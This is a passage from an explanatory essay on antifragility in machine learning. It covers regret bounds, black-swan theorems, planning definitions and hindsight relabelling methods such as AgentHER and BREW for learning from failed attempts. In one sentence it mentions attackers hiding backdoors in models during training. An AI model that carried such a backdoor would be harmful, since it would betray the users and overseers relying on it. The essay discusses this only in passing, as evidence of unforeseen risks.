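Jin and Lee doubt that there is a lasting robust class between fragile and antifragile. They argue that threats keep accumulating, so a system that doesn't close its gap will fall behind. That is plausible for a spam filter or a language model, but much less so for a program that plays noughts and crosses. The running average also makes robust systems hard to identify, because it can keep falling after a system has stopped learning. A system with gaps of 10, 0, 0 and 0 learned only once, but its averages are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, and they will keep falling if the gap stays at 0. And because the standard may move, a filter whose performance never changes can count as fragile merely because a better filter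 has become possible, even though nothing has harmed it.

### Is such a learner possible?

Theorists have proved lower bounds on dynamic regret that no learner can beat. For example, the coin-tossing customers change their wishes about 50 times over 100 days, and the baker's expected regret is at least 25. Over 400 days, their wishes change about 200 times, and her expected regret is at least 100. The regret is always about half the variation, so the response is linear.

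Giving her more time between changes doesn't help. If the customers toss the coin only on Mondays, she can get the other six days right, but her average loss each Monday is still 0.25, so her regret again grows in proportion to the number of changes. This rules out Jin's antifragility of any fixed order if the definition covers every possible sequence.

Besbes and colleagues proved that, in general, if the total change in the costs grows at least in proportion to time, so does any learner's worst-case regret. If it grows more slowly, regret per round can fall to zero, but change still increases total regret. With only noisy feedback, the lowest achievable regret is of the order of V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the total change and T is the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, again ignoring constants, this is about 100 when V is 1 and 200 when V is 8, compared with about 32 in a world that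 doesn't change.

They also showed that an ordinary learning algorithm can reach this limit if it is restarted at regular intervals. Shorter intervals help it keep up with changes but leave it less time to learn before the next restart. This result is rather discouraging for antifragility. The algorithm discards most of its experience at every restart, so it can hardly be learning from past changes, yet in the worst case no other learner does better by more than a constant factor.

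Jin answers that real environments are rarely the worst case. The proofs use unpredictable changes, while real changes often have structure, such as smooth trends, physical laws or a limited number of hidden situations that recur. Suppose the demand for rye depends on whether a ferry has come in. The baker loses out on the first few switches, until she notices the connection and starts reading the timetable. If she loses 5 before then, her total loss is 5 whether demand has switched ten times or a hundred. Jin cites research in which regret is sublinear however often the environment switches, as long as the number of hidden situations is small enough.

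This is a good answer, but it narrows the claim from every sequence with blocks of K rounds to only those with a structure that the learner can discover. Jin also warns that assuming smoothness and predictability may exclude the surprises that antifragility is supposed to prepare for, and that existing methods fall short when new situations keep appearing. It would be safer to call a learner antifragile to a certain family of changes than simply antifragile.

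A more general objection, unrelated to regret, is that very few arrangements of a machine's parts work, so a random disturbance will almost always make a working machine worse, unless it was in an exceptionally bad state to begin with. Improvement requires a process that selects, such as intelligence or natural selection. This is true, but it only rules out gains from disturbance alone. The bacteria that evolve drug resistance have natural selection, and the baker can compare what she baked with what she sold. So in any claim of antifragility, we should look for a process that can tell a better response from a worse one and keep the better one. The system will learn nothing from a disturbance that destroys this process or that the process can't interpret.

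### Are catastrophes unavoidable?

To support their case for antifragility, Jin and Lee argue that no complex AI system can avoid unforeseen catastrophes. They adapt this argument from *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024). A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences, which most researchers have blamed on a changing world. Lee and colleagues argue that black swans can also happen in a world that stays the same, if people misjudge how likely or how harmful something is. Their example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours although, in their account, only investors' perception of the bank had changed.

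The model contains two worlds, one true and one perceived. In the true world, each action has its own rewards and probabilities of leading to each state. The perceived world has the same states and actions, but its rewards and probabilities are distorted. The question is whether the best policy in the perceived world is also the best in the true one. Suppose a householder has a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10. Insurance at a price of 5 is worth buying. If she believes the loss is impossible, she will decline the insurance and be 5 worse off on average.

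Lee and colleagues prove that misperception is harmless in a single-step decision, because a distortion that keeps rewards in the right order doesn't change which reward is highest. They state that the same holds for worlds with only two states. They also prove that misperception can change the best policy in some worlds with three states and two steps.

The two-state result seems to need a further assumption, that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action. For example, a machine may be either working or broken. Running it fast earns 100 a week with a 10 percent chance of breaking it, running it slowly earns 50 without risk, and a broken machine costs 500 a week. Over two weeks, running it slowly and then fast earns 150, while running it fast both times earns 140 on average, since a breakdown in the second week costs nothing within that period. An operator who believes the risk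 is 1 percent expects to earn 194 from running it fast both times, and so wrongly chooses to do that. Misperception can therefore do harm even in a world with two states, which is simpler than the theorem suggests.

Jin and Lee make the stronger claim that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted perception under which the policy that seems best is catastrophically bad in reality. They conclude that black swans are inevitable once an environment is rich enough. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a given system may not have the harmful misperception even if it is possible. The construction also can't work in every such environment, because if all rewards are equal, no policy is worse than any other.

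Their more careful result gives conditions under which a gap must exist:

1. The system judges the truly best policy about right, with an error of at most ε.
2. It badly misjudges the policy that it actually chooses, with an error of at least c.
3. In its own eyes, the chosen policy is better than the truly best one by at most δ.

If c is larger than δ + ε, the system's choice loses it at least c − (δ + ε). Suppose the best policy is worth 100 and the system values it at 98, so ε is 2. The system chooses a policy that it values at 101, so δ is 3, but that policy is really worth 71, so c is 30. The loss is guaranteed to be at least 25, and is actually 29.

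This is correct, but the result depends mostly on the second condition, which assumes a serious blind spot from the start. To justify that assumption, Jin and Lee use another theorem by Lee and colleagues. It shows that as a learner collects more data, its estimates converge on the world it perceives and not on the true one. The remaining error has a lower bound that more data of the same kind will not reduce. But the bound shrinks to zero as the learner corrects its perception, so it lasts only as long as the blind spot does.

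A final theorem concerns how soon a learner will encounter a black swan. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other in a single step. Under this assumption, an event with a 1 percent chance at each step has a 63 percent chance of occurring within 100 steps and a 99 percent chance within about 460. Real systems often violate the assumption. For example, a rocket that has exploded can't return to the launch pad.

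Jin and Lee also give two practical reasons to expect blind spots. AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least some of them must be wrong. Attackers also keep finding methods that experts had thought impractical, such as hiding a backdoor in a model during training. The disagreement doesn't show that the people who run a particular system are wrong. The history of attacks is better evidence, and it makes further surprises very likely even without a theorem. Jin and Lee concede that perfect avoidance is unrealistic and aim to reduce the gap over time.

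### A definition for robots that make plans

Some definitions do without regret. Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath (2018), in *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, define all four terms for machines that reach goals by planning sequences of actions. A hazard is a sudden jump from one state to another, as when a robot skids on oil. Their definitions of a plan are simple:

- A **fragile** plan passes through a state where a hazard can strike and leave the robot with no way to reach its goal.
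- A **robust** plan avoids every state where a hazard can strike.
- A **resilient** plan may meet a hazard, but there is always another plan that leads from there to the goal.

A system is fragile if, for some mission, every available plan is fragile. It is robust if every mission has at least one robust plan, and resilient if every plan for every mission is resilient. It is antifragile if, whenever it is fragile, it eventually becomes robust or resilient.

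Mujumdar and colleagues illustrate this with a wheeled robot on a five-by-six grid. It normally uses two actions, a full move and a full turn. It also has a small move and a small turn, but these need finer sensors and slow down planning, so the planner normally can't use them. When the robot skids on an oil spill, a control program identifies the oil and makes the small actions available. The robot uses them to move out of the spill and continue to its goal. On its next mission, it avoids the spills it knows about and easily handles a new one. It could also plan a shorter route through the oil.

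This definition has an advantage over a trend in regret because it specifies what the robot has gained, which is plans it didn't have before. But it has the form "if fragile, then eventually not fragile", which is true of anything that was never fragile. A robot that was robust from the start and learns nothing is therefore antifragile. So is a robot that an engineer upgrades years later for some other reason, since "eventually" sets no deadline and the definition doesn't require the hazard to cause the improvement. In the model, the robot can also reset from every state, so no hazard can destroy it. Mujumdar and colleagues call their work preliminary, and the oil spill is an illustration rather than an experiment.

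### Better than without the event

To avoid these problems, a definition has to compare the learner's performance after an adverse event with how it would have performed without the event. An antifragile learner does better than it would have done otherwise. The comparison is called counterfactual because one of the two histories never happened. To make it exact, the learner must start out the same and have the same resources in both histories, and where chance plays a part, the comparison is between averages. The other terms can also use performance without the event as the baseline, in place of the learner's earlier performance. A fragile learner ends up below this baseline, a robust one stays level with it, and a resilient one falls below it but catches up.

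Existing measures come close to such a definition. In *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction*, Pineda, Kim and Gershenson (2018) based their measure on how perturbations change the "satisfaction" of simulated networks of on-off switches. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes this measure as positive if perturbations improve a system's performance, negative if they lower it and zero if they make no difference. These three results correspond to antifragile, fragile and robust systems, respectively.

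Flowerday and colleagues' post-disruption gain is slightly different because it compares the system before and after a disruption, without accounting for what the system would have learned anyway. They point out that even this comparison is often infeasible when there is only one power station or water plant to test, unless its operators have a simulated copy, a separate control system or a way to undo the changes. The counterfactual definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can observe one system both with and without an event.

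It is still worth the trouble, because a system's own record can be compatible with any answer. The table compares the definition with Jin and Lee's, using gaps to the best policy at three successive updates, where smaller is better:

| Gaps with the event | Gaps without it | By the running average | By comparison at the third update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 4 | 10, 8, 6 | antifragile | antifragile (gap smaller by 2) |
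| 10, 2, 4 | 10, 3, 1 | antifragile | fragile (gap larger by 3) |
| 10, 8, 6 | 10, 8, 6 | antifragile | robust (no difference) |
| 5, 6, 7 | 5, 8, 11 | fragile | antifragile (gap smaller by 4) |

The first two systems have identical records, but the event helped one and harmed the other. The last system might be a spam filter that falls further behind at every update because spammers improve faster than it does. An early attack still helped it, because without that attack it would have fallen behind faster.

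## What is the difference between learning about failures and learning from failures as successes?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools such as web search, to find a supplier that sells a certain valve for $50 or less. The agent checks seven suppliers, but the cheapest charges $52, so the search fails.

An agent that learns about failures might record that the search failed because none of the seven suppliers sells the valve for $50 or less. If the same request comes again, it can try other suppliers first. An agent that learns from failures as successes might store the same search as a good example of a different task, comparing seven suppliers and naming the cheapest, and follow that example when someone asks for a comparison. Ding (2026) uses a case like this in *AgentHER* to argue that failed attempts are often correct work for a goal other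 than the one the agent was given.

Both agents have the same record of what happened, so they are easiest to tell apart by what they do next. The agent that learned about the failure is less likely to repeat the search in the same situation, while the agent that learned from the failure as a success is more likely to repeat the search where it would work.

Some robots learn which movements failed but not why. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026), each attempt at a task scores +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Training then makes the robot's movements more like those that succeeded and less like those that failed. The purchasing agent also knows why its search failed, so it can tell when the warning no longer applies, for example because a supplier has cut its price.

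A learner can also do both with a single attempt. For example, a household robot may fill the kettle correctly but drop the cup of tea on the way to the table. *EmbodiExp* (2026) splits each attempt into subgoals, keeps the behaviour that worked, and adds warnings about which operations failed and under what conditions.

Neither phrase is an established technical term. *MemeMind* (2026) groups several methods under "Learning from Failed Experience", including some that reinterpret a failure by what it achieved and some that supply the right answer. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) makes a similar distinction in different terms. Some researchers turn wrong attempts into positive examples, often by having a teacher model correct them, while others explicitly mark them as negative. Correcting an attempt also differs from changing its goal. The method in *MemeMind* keeps the original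 request and gathers new evidence to meet it, as if the purchasing agent then found an eighth supplier that charges $49.

When people say that a failure was a success, they can mean at least three things. The attempt may have achieved a different goal, answered a question, or harmed one part of a larger system in a way that improved the whole. Only an attempt that achieved a different goal gives the learner something to copy.

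### When a failed attempt achieves a different goal

In a talk that STVP published, Taleb gives the example of Viagra. Researchers were testing it as a blood pressure medicine when they noticed the side effect that made it famous. Machines can make this kind of switch in goals automatically through hindsight relabelling, which replaces the goal of a failed attempt with one the attempt reached.

One can always find some goal that an attempt achieved. A student who fails an exam, for example, may still have handed in her paper on time. The new goal is useful only if the attempt really achieved it and someone will want it achieved in future. The supplier comparison meets both conditions if the agent read the prices correctly and the company sometimes needs comparisons. But the company still has no valve, so the original attempt remains a failure.

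### When a failure answers a question

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science advances when scientists propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. "Every refutation should be regarded as a great success," he wrote, in a passage that the economist Boland quotes. Popper credited both the scientist who refutes a theory and the one who proposed it, because the theory suggested the experiment that refuted it.

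One of Popper's examples is a theory of light and matter that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published in 1924. It implied that energy is conserved only on average, not in each individual event. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger soon refuted it with an experiment that detected the individual events. Physicists had learned something important, but they did not start using the theory for another purpose. In the terms used here, this is learning about failures, even though Popper calls the refutation a success.

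Popper argued that scientists need some successful predictions, as well as refutations, to show which parts of their theories work. If every new theory failed its first test, they would soon be lost, because they could not tell which part of each theory to blame. Physics World's *Finding the flaw in falsifiability* adds that a failed test may cast doubt on background assumptions instead of on the theory itself. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's list of suppliers is out of date, the agent may wrongly conclude that nobody sells the valve for $50.

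Some experiments are informative whichever way they turn out. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty purified DNA from a dangerous strain of pneumonia bacteria and transferred it to a harmless strain. The harmless bacteria became dangerous and passed the trait on to their descendants, which was strong evidence that DNA carries genetic information. If the harmless bacteria had not changed, that would have been evidence against the idea, provided the purification had not damaged the DNA.

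Other experiments are interesting only if they work. Some psychologists tested whether standing in an expansive "power pose" changes hormone levels. If the first study had found no effect, few people would have cared, because few expected an effect. Suppose a scientist gives an idea a 5 percent chance of being right. A decisive failure can raise her confidence that it is wrong only from 95 to 100 percent. If she had given it a 50 percent chance, she would learn much more from the same failure. The value of a failure can therefore change over time, and failed attempts to repeat the power pose result became informative once many people believed it.

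A simple game shows how much a failure can be worth. A bag holds nine white marbles and one red one. A player pays 50 cents a draw and may draw up to five times. If she draws the red marble, she wins $10 and the game ends. In one version she puts each white marble back before drawing again, and in the other she leaves it out.

| | White marbles go back | White marbles stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning within five draws | 41% | 50% |
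| Average winnings | $4.10 | $5.00 |
| Average cost of the draws | $2.05 | $2.00 |
| Average profit | $2.05 | $3.00 |

The first draw is the same in both versions, so they differ only after a miss. If the white marbles go back, the player's chance on every draw is 1 in 10. If they stay out, her chance rises to 1 in 9 after one miss, 1 in 8 after two, and 1 in 6 by the fifth draw. After one miss, the rest of the game is worth $2.78 to her if the white marble stays out and $1.72 if it goes back.

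A hit would still have been much better, since it pays $10. A miss leaves the player slightly worse off than if she had skipped the draw. Skipping would have saved her 50 cents and left her with four draws from a full bag, which are worth $2.30. The miss raises the value of those four draws by 48 cents, but the draw costs 50 cents. At 40 cents a draw, the miss would leave her about 7 cents better off than skipping. So by the counterfactual definition, the same game can be slightly fragile or slightly antifragile to a miss, depending on the price of a draw.

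Taleb's description of good trial and error fits the version in which the marbles stay out. In the STVP talk, he assumes that a rational person will not make the same trial twice. In a passage from *Antifragile* quoted in the blog post *Mistakes = information*, he calls an informative attempt "more like an expense than an error". This is also learning about failures, because the player treats each white marble as a miss and rules it out. A miss would achieve a different goal only if, say, someone offered her 20 cents for white marbles.

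### When the loss of a part improves the whole

According to The New York Review of Books, Popper compared conjectures to mutations. Most mutations are fatal to the organism that carries them, and natural selection removes them much as tests remove bad theories. But Bohr lost a theory and carried on as a physicist, whereas an organism with a fatal mutation learns nothing from its death. Any gain goes to the population, as with drug-resistant bacteria.

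The population becomes better suited to its conditions. Astral Codex Ten compares animals that live at a constant 70 degrees with animals that live through wild swings in temperature. Each group would outcompete the other in its own environment, so neither is better overall. A population that has survived many cold winters may be antifragile to cold but no better at anything else.

Taleb similarly argues that individual firms are fragile but their failures strengthen the economy. Law & Liberty's *Salutary Failures* quotes his remark that he feels ungrateful towards a man who opened a restaurant and failed, because he enjoys a nice meal while the man is "probably eating canned tuna". Taleb compares such people to soldiers who die for their country, writes that "there is no such thing as a failed entrepreneur", and proposes a National Entrepreneur Day to thank them. The tribute is generous,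 but it doesn't restore the savings the restaurant owner lost.

Knott and Posen (2005), in *Is failure good?*, tried to measure the gain by studying US commercial banks from 1984 to 1997. They concluded that failed firms lowered the industry's costs by more, on average, than the new firms themselves lost. According to the University of Michigan's *Business failures good for the economy*, each failed entrant reduced the surviving banks' costs by an average of 1.3 percent a year, or more than $7 million in total. This was partly because new competitors forced established banks to become more efficient. The newcomers also trained staff and advertised, which helped other banks.

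These figures are weaker evidence for a benefit of failure than they seem. Posen acknowledges that the benefits from training and advertising occur even when no bank fails, so part of the gain comes from having more banks rather than from losing them. The nearly 800 failed entrants had also made an average profit of more than $15 million, which presumably most bankrupt restaurant owners have not. And a firm's profits don't include the harm its closure does to other people, such as its employees.

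In *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) examined those costs for workers at all the firms that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. They compared each worker's earnings with an estimate of what the worker would have earned if the firm had stayed open. The most common loss over five years was about three months' pay. A minority of workers suffered catastrophic losses, while about a quarter earned more than the estimate. The workers who did best tended to change occupation, industry or region immediately. But even people with the same job at the same firm had very different results, and luck seems to have played a large part. The closures therefore harmed most of the workers, regardless of their effect on the economy.

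It also matters whether the people harmed by a failure agreed to the risk. An entrepreneur chooses to take a risk and may become rich. Taleb says that every plane crash makes flying safer, and he repeats the engineer Henry Petroski's argument that the sinking of the Titanic prevented a worse disaster with a larger ship. But the passengers had not agreed to improve the safety of later travellers. Taleb proposes an ethical rule against gaining antifragility at the expense of other people's fragility. This rule is hard to reconcile with his praise for an economy that depends on fragile firms, unless the people who bear the losses choose the risk or receive something in return.

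### Does the way of learning determine the class?

Taleb's advice for becoming antifragile includes learning about failures. The last of his seven rules of antifragility, listed in Farnam Street's *Seven Rules of Anti-Fragility*, is "Better cataloguing of negative results", which means recording failures as failures. This contradicts a pairing that his table encourages, in which learning about failures is robust and learning from failures as successes is antifragile. The table describes mistakes as "just information" in its robust column and as welcome in its antifragile one.

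Experiments with language models also contradict it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems only by making their wrong answers less likely. One of the models then solved 94.0 percent of the problems in a standard test on the first try, compared with 93.9 percent after training with a common method that uses both right and wrong answers. Training only on right answers did not improve this model.

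The method works because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer half the time, the right answer 40 percent of the time and another wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If training halves the share of the first wrong answer and the other two gain in proportion to their original shares, the right answer rises to 60 percent. This would not help a model that never gave the right answer. But the model in the experiment scored 94.5 percent before this training when it was allowed to reason at length, so the training mostly brought out an ability it already had.

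*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) reports a similar result with multiple-choice questions. During a critical phase of training, models that also learned from wrong answers improved much more per example than models that learned only from right ones.

Ding's results favour learning from failures as successes. Agents that learned from failed attempts with a note that they had failed did only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points better than agents that learned from the same attempts without the note. Replacing the attempts' original goals with ones they had achieved added 12 to 18 points. But the note did not explain what had gone wrong, and the agents still trained by imitating the failed attempts. The results show that such a note adds little, but they are much weaker evidence about records that include causes.

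Treating failures as successes can also go wrong, especially if the learner copies a failed attempt without changing its goal. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), researchers trained two models to operate a computer through typed commands by having them imitate 2,500 failed attempts by another model. The smaller model then succeeded at only 3.5 percent of its tasks, compared with at least 5.6 percent after imitating successes. The larger one succeeded at 16.1 percent, slightly more than the 15.4 percent it reached after imitating 8,100 successful attempts by a different model. The researchers suggest that a capable enough model can pick up useful habits, such as checking its work, from failed attempts.

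*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in mathematics. A model trained on reasoning that ended in wrong answers improved greatly, because the reasoning contained useful steps. But the reasoning also contained flawed steps, and the model did 5 to 10 percent worse than one trained on reasoning that ended in right answers.

In these two studies, copying failures was mostly less useful than copying successes. That doesn't mean it did harm, but it could. Suppose the purchasing agent forgot to include delivery charges and so named the wrong supplier as the cheapest. If it stores that comparison as an example to copy, it will learn to leave out delivery charges, even if it usually remembered them before.

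A record of failures can also do harm if it gives the wrong cause. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study*, a news report on research by Anne Miner and her team, describes a "poisoned-well effect", in which firms avoid a practice because they wrongly blame it for a competitor's failure. A firm that recognizes this mistake can profit by adopting the practice.

How a system learns from failures and whether it is fragile, robust or antifragile are therefore separate questions. The purchasing agent could end up in any of the three classes by either route:

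| Effect on later work | It stores the search as a failure | It stores the search as a success |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse** (fragile) | It avoids the seven suppliers for good and misses a price cut | It copies a comparison that left out delivery charges |
| **About the same** (robust) | Nobody asks for that valve again | It could already compare suppliers just as well |
| **Better** (antifragile) | It skips the seven suppliers next time and has time to find a cheaper one | It learns to make more careful comparisons and uses this in many later tasks |

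The result depends on whether the lesson is true, whether it still applies when the agent uses it, and whether its benefit outweighs the harm from the failure. If the failed search delayed a factory for a week, even a correct and useful lesson might not make up for the delay.

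## How can a machine turn a failed attempt into a successful example?

Hindsight relabelling, the switch of goals described above, can turn a failed attempt into a successful example. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method and illustrates it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard learning program would learn only that this shot doesn't score. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

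The method was designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring reward. The simplest reward depends only on whether the program has reached its goal, so engineers don't have to design a more detailed one. But an untrained program may never reach the goal and so never receive a reward.

### A near miss on a grid

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left square of a three-by-three grid, (1, 1), and has to reach the top right square, (3, 3). A move earns 0 if it lands on the goal and −1 if it doesn't. The robot moves right, right and up, and stops one square short.

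| Move | Square reached | Reward if the goal is (3, 3) | Reward if the goal is (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Right | (3, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Up | (3, 2) | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every move earned −1. Three moves into a wall would have earned the same, so a near miss gets no more reward than aimless wandering.

The learner estimates how much reward will follow each move, counting rewards 2 percent less for every step of delay. As long as the robot never reaches (3, 3), its estimates for that goal all approach −50, the sum of −1, −0.98, −0.96 and so on, which leaves it no reason to prefer one move to another.

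Hindsight relabelling copies the attempt, changes the goal in the copy to (3, 2) and recomputes the reward for each move by the same rule. The last move now gets a reward of 0. If the robot can then stay on its goal and keep getting 0, the estimates for the three moves become −1.98, −1 and 0. These are much higher than −50, so the robot will tend to repeat the moves when its goal is (3, 2).

This also helps with (3, 3), because the learner trains one neural network that takes both the robot's position and the goal as inputs. From attempts that ended in various squares, the network can learn that goals in higher rows need more moves up. The robot also gets close to (3, 3) more often, and one exploratory move may then take it there.

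The swap is valid because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses but not where they lead. Moving up from (3, 1) leads to (3, 2) whatever the robot was trying to do. The swap still requires a learning algorithm that can learn from moves made while pursuing a different goal, and a rule for computing the reward under any goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a row of switches. Each move flips one switch, and the goal is to reach a randomly chosen pattern. Thirteen switches have 8,192 possible patterns, and 50 have more than a thousand trillion. A standard algorithm could solve the task with up to 13 switches, while the same algorithm with relabelling easily solved it with 50.

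The researchers then simulated a robot arm that had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling. With the best version of relabelling, it learned all three almost perfectly, although half of its training attempts at lifting started with the box already in its grip. On a physical robot, the lifting program succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in the observed positions, it succeeded in all five.

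The researchers also tried more informative rewards, based on the distance between the box and the target, but the arm then failed all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some experiments it learned not to touch the box at all, presumably because pushing the box the wrong way reduced its reward.

The method worked best when the substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight of them for each move. With more than eight, performance fell because too few of the stored moves still had their original goal, so the method depends partly on records of what the robot failed to do.

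### Writing a new goal in words

A program can read a robot arm's new goal directly from the position of the box. An AI agent that searches websites has a goal written in ordinary language, and someone or something has to work out what a failed search achieved. Ding's AgentHER uses language models for this. It has four main steps:

1. **Sort the failures.** AgentHER assigns each attempt to one of six types, such as incomplete work, a missed constraint or a tool error. It discards attempts with serious flaws, such as invented observations, and those that contain nothing useful.
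2. **Extract what the attempt achieved.** The summary may include only facts that appear in the record.
3. **Write a new request.** A language model writes a request that the attempt would satisfy. It has to sound like something a real user might ask, and be about as complex as the original.
4. **Check the match.** A second model, from a different company, compares the new request with the full record. AgentHER normally keeps the pair only if both models are confident enough.

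In one example, a user asks for their open issues on a software project that have had no update in the last 30 days. The agent finds 11 open issues, filters them by date and is left with eight recent ones. It reports eight open issues and says none is out of date. AgentHER changes the request to ask for a list of all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates, and both models accept the match.

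In Ding's example, if 11 issues are open and eight are recent, the other three are the ones the user wanted, so the agent's answer was wrong. The answer also doesn't satisfy the new request, because it mentions only eight of the 11 issues. An agent trained on this example could learn to leave things out.

Such errors seem to be uncommon. Three doctoral students checked a sample of the accepted pairs and judged 97.1 percent of those from web tasks valid. They also judged 38.7 percent of the rejected pairs valid, so the filter discards some good examples.

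For the main experiment, Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at 612 tasks on WebArena, a set of practice websites that includes a shop and a forum. The tests used 200 other tasks. A similar experiment used ToolBench, in which agents call online services. The table gives success rates for the smallest of the four models in the main comparison. Current agents do far better, so only the differences between the rates matter here.

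| Training | Web tasks | Tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failures without a label | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Failures marked as failures | 14.5% | 55.6% |
| Successes only | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| Successes and relabelled failures | 26.5% | 72.6% |

The gains given earlier, 0.4 to 0.8 points from marking and 12 to 18 points from relabelling, cover all four models and both sets of tasks. In relative terms, marking raised the success rate on the web tasks in the table by about 4 percent, and relabelling raised it by about 91 percent.

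But the new goals account for only part of this gain. AgentHER also discards the worst failures and gives the model extra training to recognize that an attempt fits its new request better than its old one. Without this extra training, the success rate on web tasks was 24.0 percent. Ding doesn't say whether the models trained on unlabelled or marked failures were also trained on the 500 successes.

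A test with random requests gives a better estimate of what the new goals contribute. When AgentHER gave each attempt a random request, the model still reached 20.4 percent. Requests that fitted the attempts therefore added about six points, which is roughly half of the 12.6-point difference between relabelled and unlabelled failures but still about ten times as much as marking added.

Relabelling helped most with incomplete attempts, where it raised success on web tasks by 11.0 points, and with attempts that missed a constraint, where it raised success by 9.6 points. Relabelling attempts with tool errors added only 2.0 points, because a crashed attempt has usually achieved little. Repeating the process helped less each time. When Ding collected new failures from the improved model and relabelled them, success rose from 26.5 to 27.9 percent, and another round raised it to 28.2 percent.

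A relabelled failure also helped much less than a success. With a simpler version of AgentHER, which used only one model to check the requests, a model needed 250 successes, plus relabelled failures, to match one trained on all 500 successes. If that version used all 3,000 failures, it accepted about 2,340 of them, so it took more than nine relabelled failures to replace one success.

### A warning or a recipe

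The purchasing agent's search could serve as a warning or as an example to follow, depending on its label. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, use this effect to build a collection of written advice. One language model reads an attempt and its label, then writes warnings if the attempt failed or instructions if it succeeded. Another combines these lessons into short documents, which the agent looks up during later tasks. The agent's parameters stay the same, unlike in AgentHER.

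After a language model writes a new task to suit a failed attempt, BREW also has the agent try that task from the beginning, which AgentHER doesn't do. About half of the failures turn into successes this way. The others remain failures but still provide warnings, which matter for agents that store lessons from failures.

Kirtania and colleagues compared collections of advice built with and without relabelling:

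| Test | No advice | Advice without relabelling | Advice with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer (agent with o3) | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| Using a computer (agent with GPT-5.2) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Customer service with tools | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Editing spreadsheets | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

Relabelling added between 1.7 and 4.9 points, but some of that gain could come from extra practice, because the agent also had to attempt the new tasks. Building the collection took about 40 percent more calls to language models. A comparison with the same number of attempts at unrelated new tasks would help to separate the effect of relabelling from that of extra practice.

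### Robots that put the wrong thing in the bowl

Some newer robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. The paper's method, Learning from Hindsight, changes the instruction to "put the tape in the bowl".

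The robot makes eight attempts at each instruction, and training makes its behaviour more like the attempts that score above the group's average and less like those that score below it. If all eight fail, they all score 0, so none differs from the average and the robot learns nothing. Suppose that two of the eight put the tape in the bowl. Under the new instruction, those two score 1 and the others score 0. The average is then 0.25, and the robot can learn from both the two successes and the six failures.

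A model watches the video of a failed attempt and writes the new instruction. It will usually find something to describe, even if the robot has only waved its arm, so Xu and colleagues let it answer "Nothing" and tell it to look for signs that the gripper touched an object. The model then scores all eight attempts under the new instruction, and can give half a point when it is unsure. Removing either the "Nothing" answer or the half point made learning less efficient.

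Changing the instruction afterwards also creates a statistical problem, because the robot might have been more or less likely to make the same movements under the new instruction. An exact correction would divide each movement's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, and multiply these ratios over every step so far. If the ratio were 0.94 at each of 400 steps, the product would be less than one ten-billionth, and the attempt would have almost no effect on training. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps the training stable.

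They tested the method on a physical robot arm that had learned nine other tasks from human demonstrations. At first, it never managed to put a green container in a bowl. After 160 practice attempts, it succeeded 56 percent of the time with relabelling and 22 percent without it. This is only one task on one robot, but results were similar in simulations, where the method needed about 6 rounds of training to match what the standard method reached in about 30.

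The new instructions have to match what the robot did. In a simulated microwave-closing task, the robot eventually succeeded 94 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts but left the movements and scores unchanged, its success rate fell to 0 percent. Random scores also helped very little, so the benefit doesn't come merely from giving the robot something to learn from.

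The robot can only learn from what it happens to do. If it keeps approaching the same mug in the same way, it will find few new goals.

### Keeping the original goal as well

A relabelled record doesn't show that the robot missed its original goal. Hindsight experience replay keeps this information by also storing a copy with the original goal, and AgentHER's second kind of training also uses the original request. But some methods only imitate relabelled attempts, which can reinforce a bad habit. If a robot always drives to the right, its relabelled attempts all show it successfully reaching places on the right. A robot that learns only from those attempts may keep driving right when someone sends it left.

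*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) combines relabelling with negative feedback. After every attempt, the program treats the robot's moves as good ones for getting to the places the robot later reached. It then checks how close the robot ended up to its original goal. If the robot was far away, the program lowers its estimate that those moves lead to that goal.

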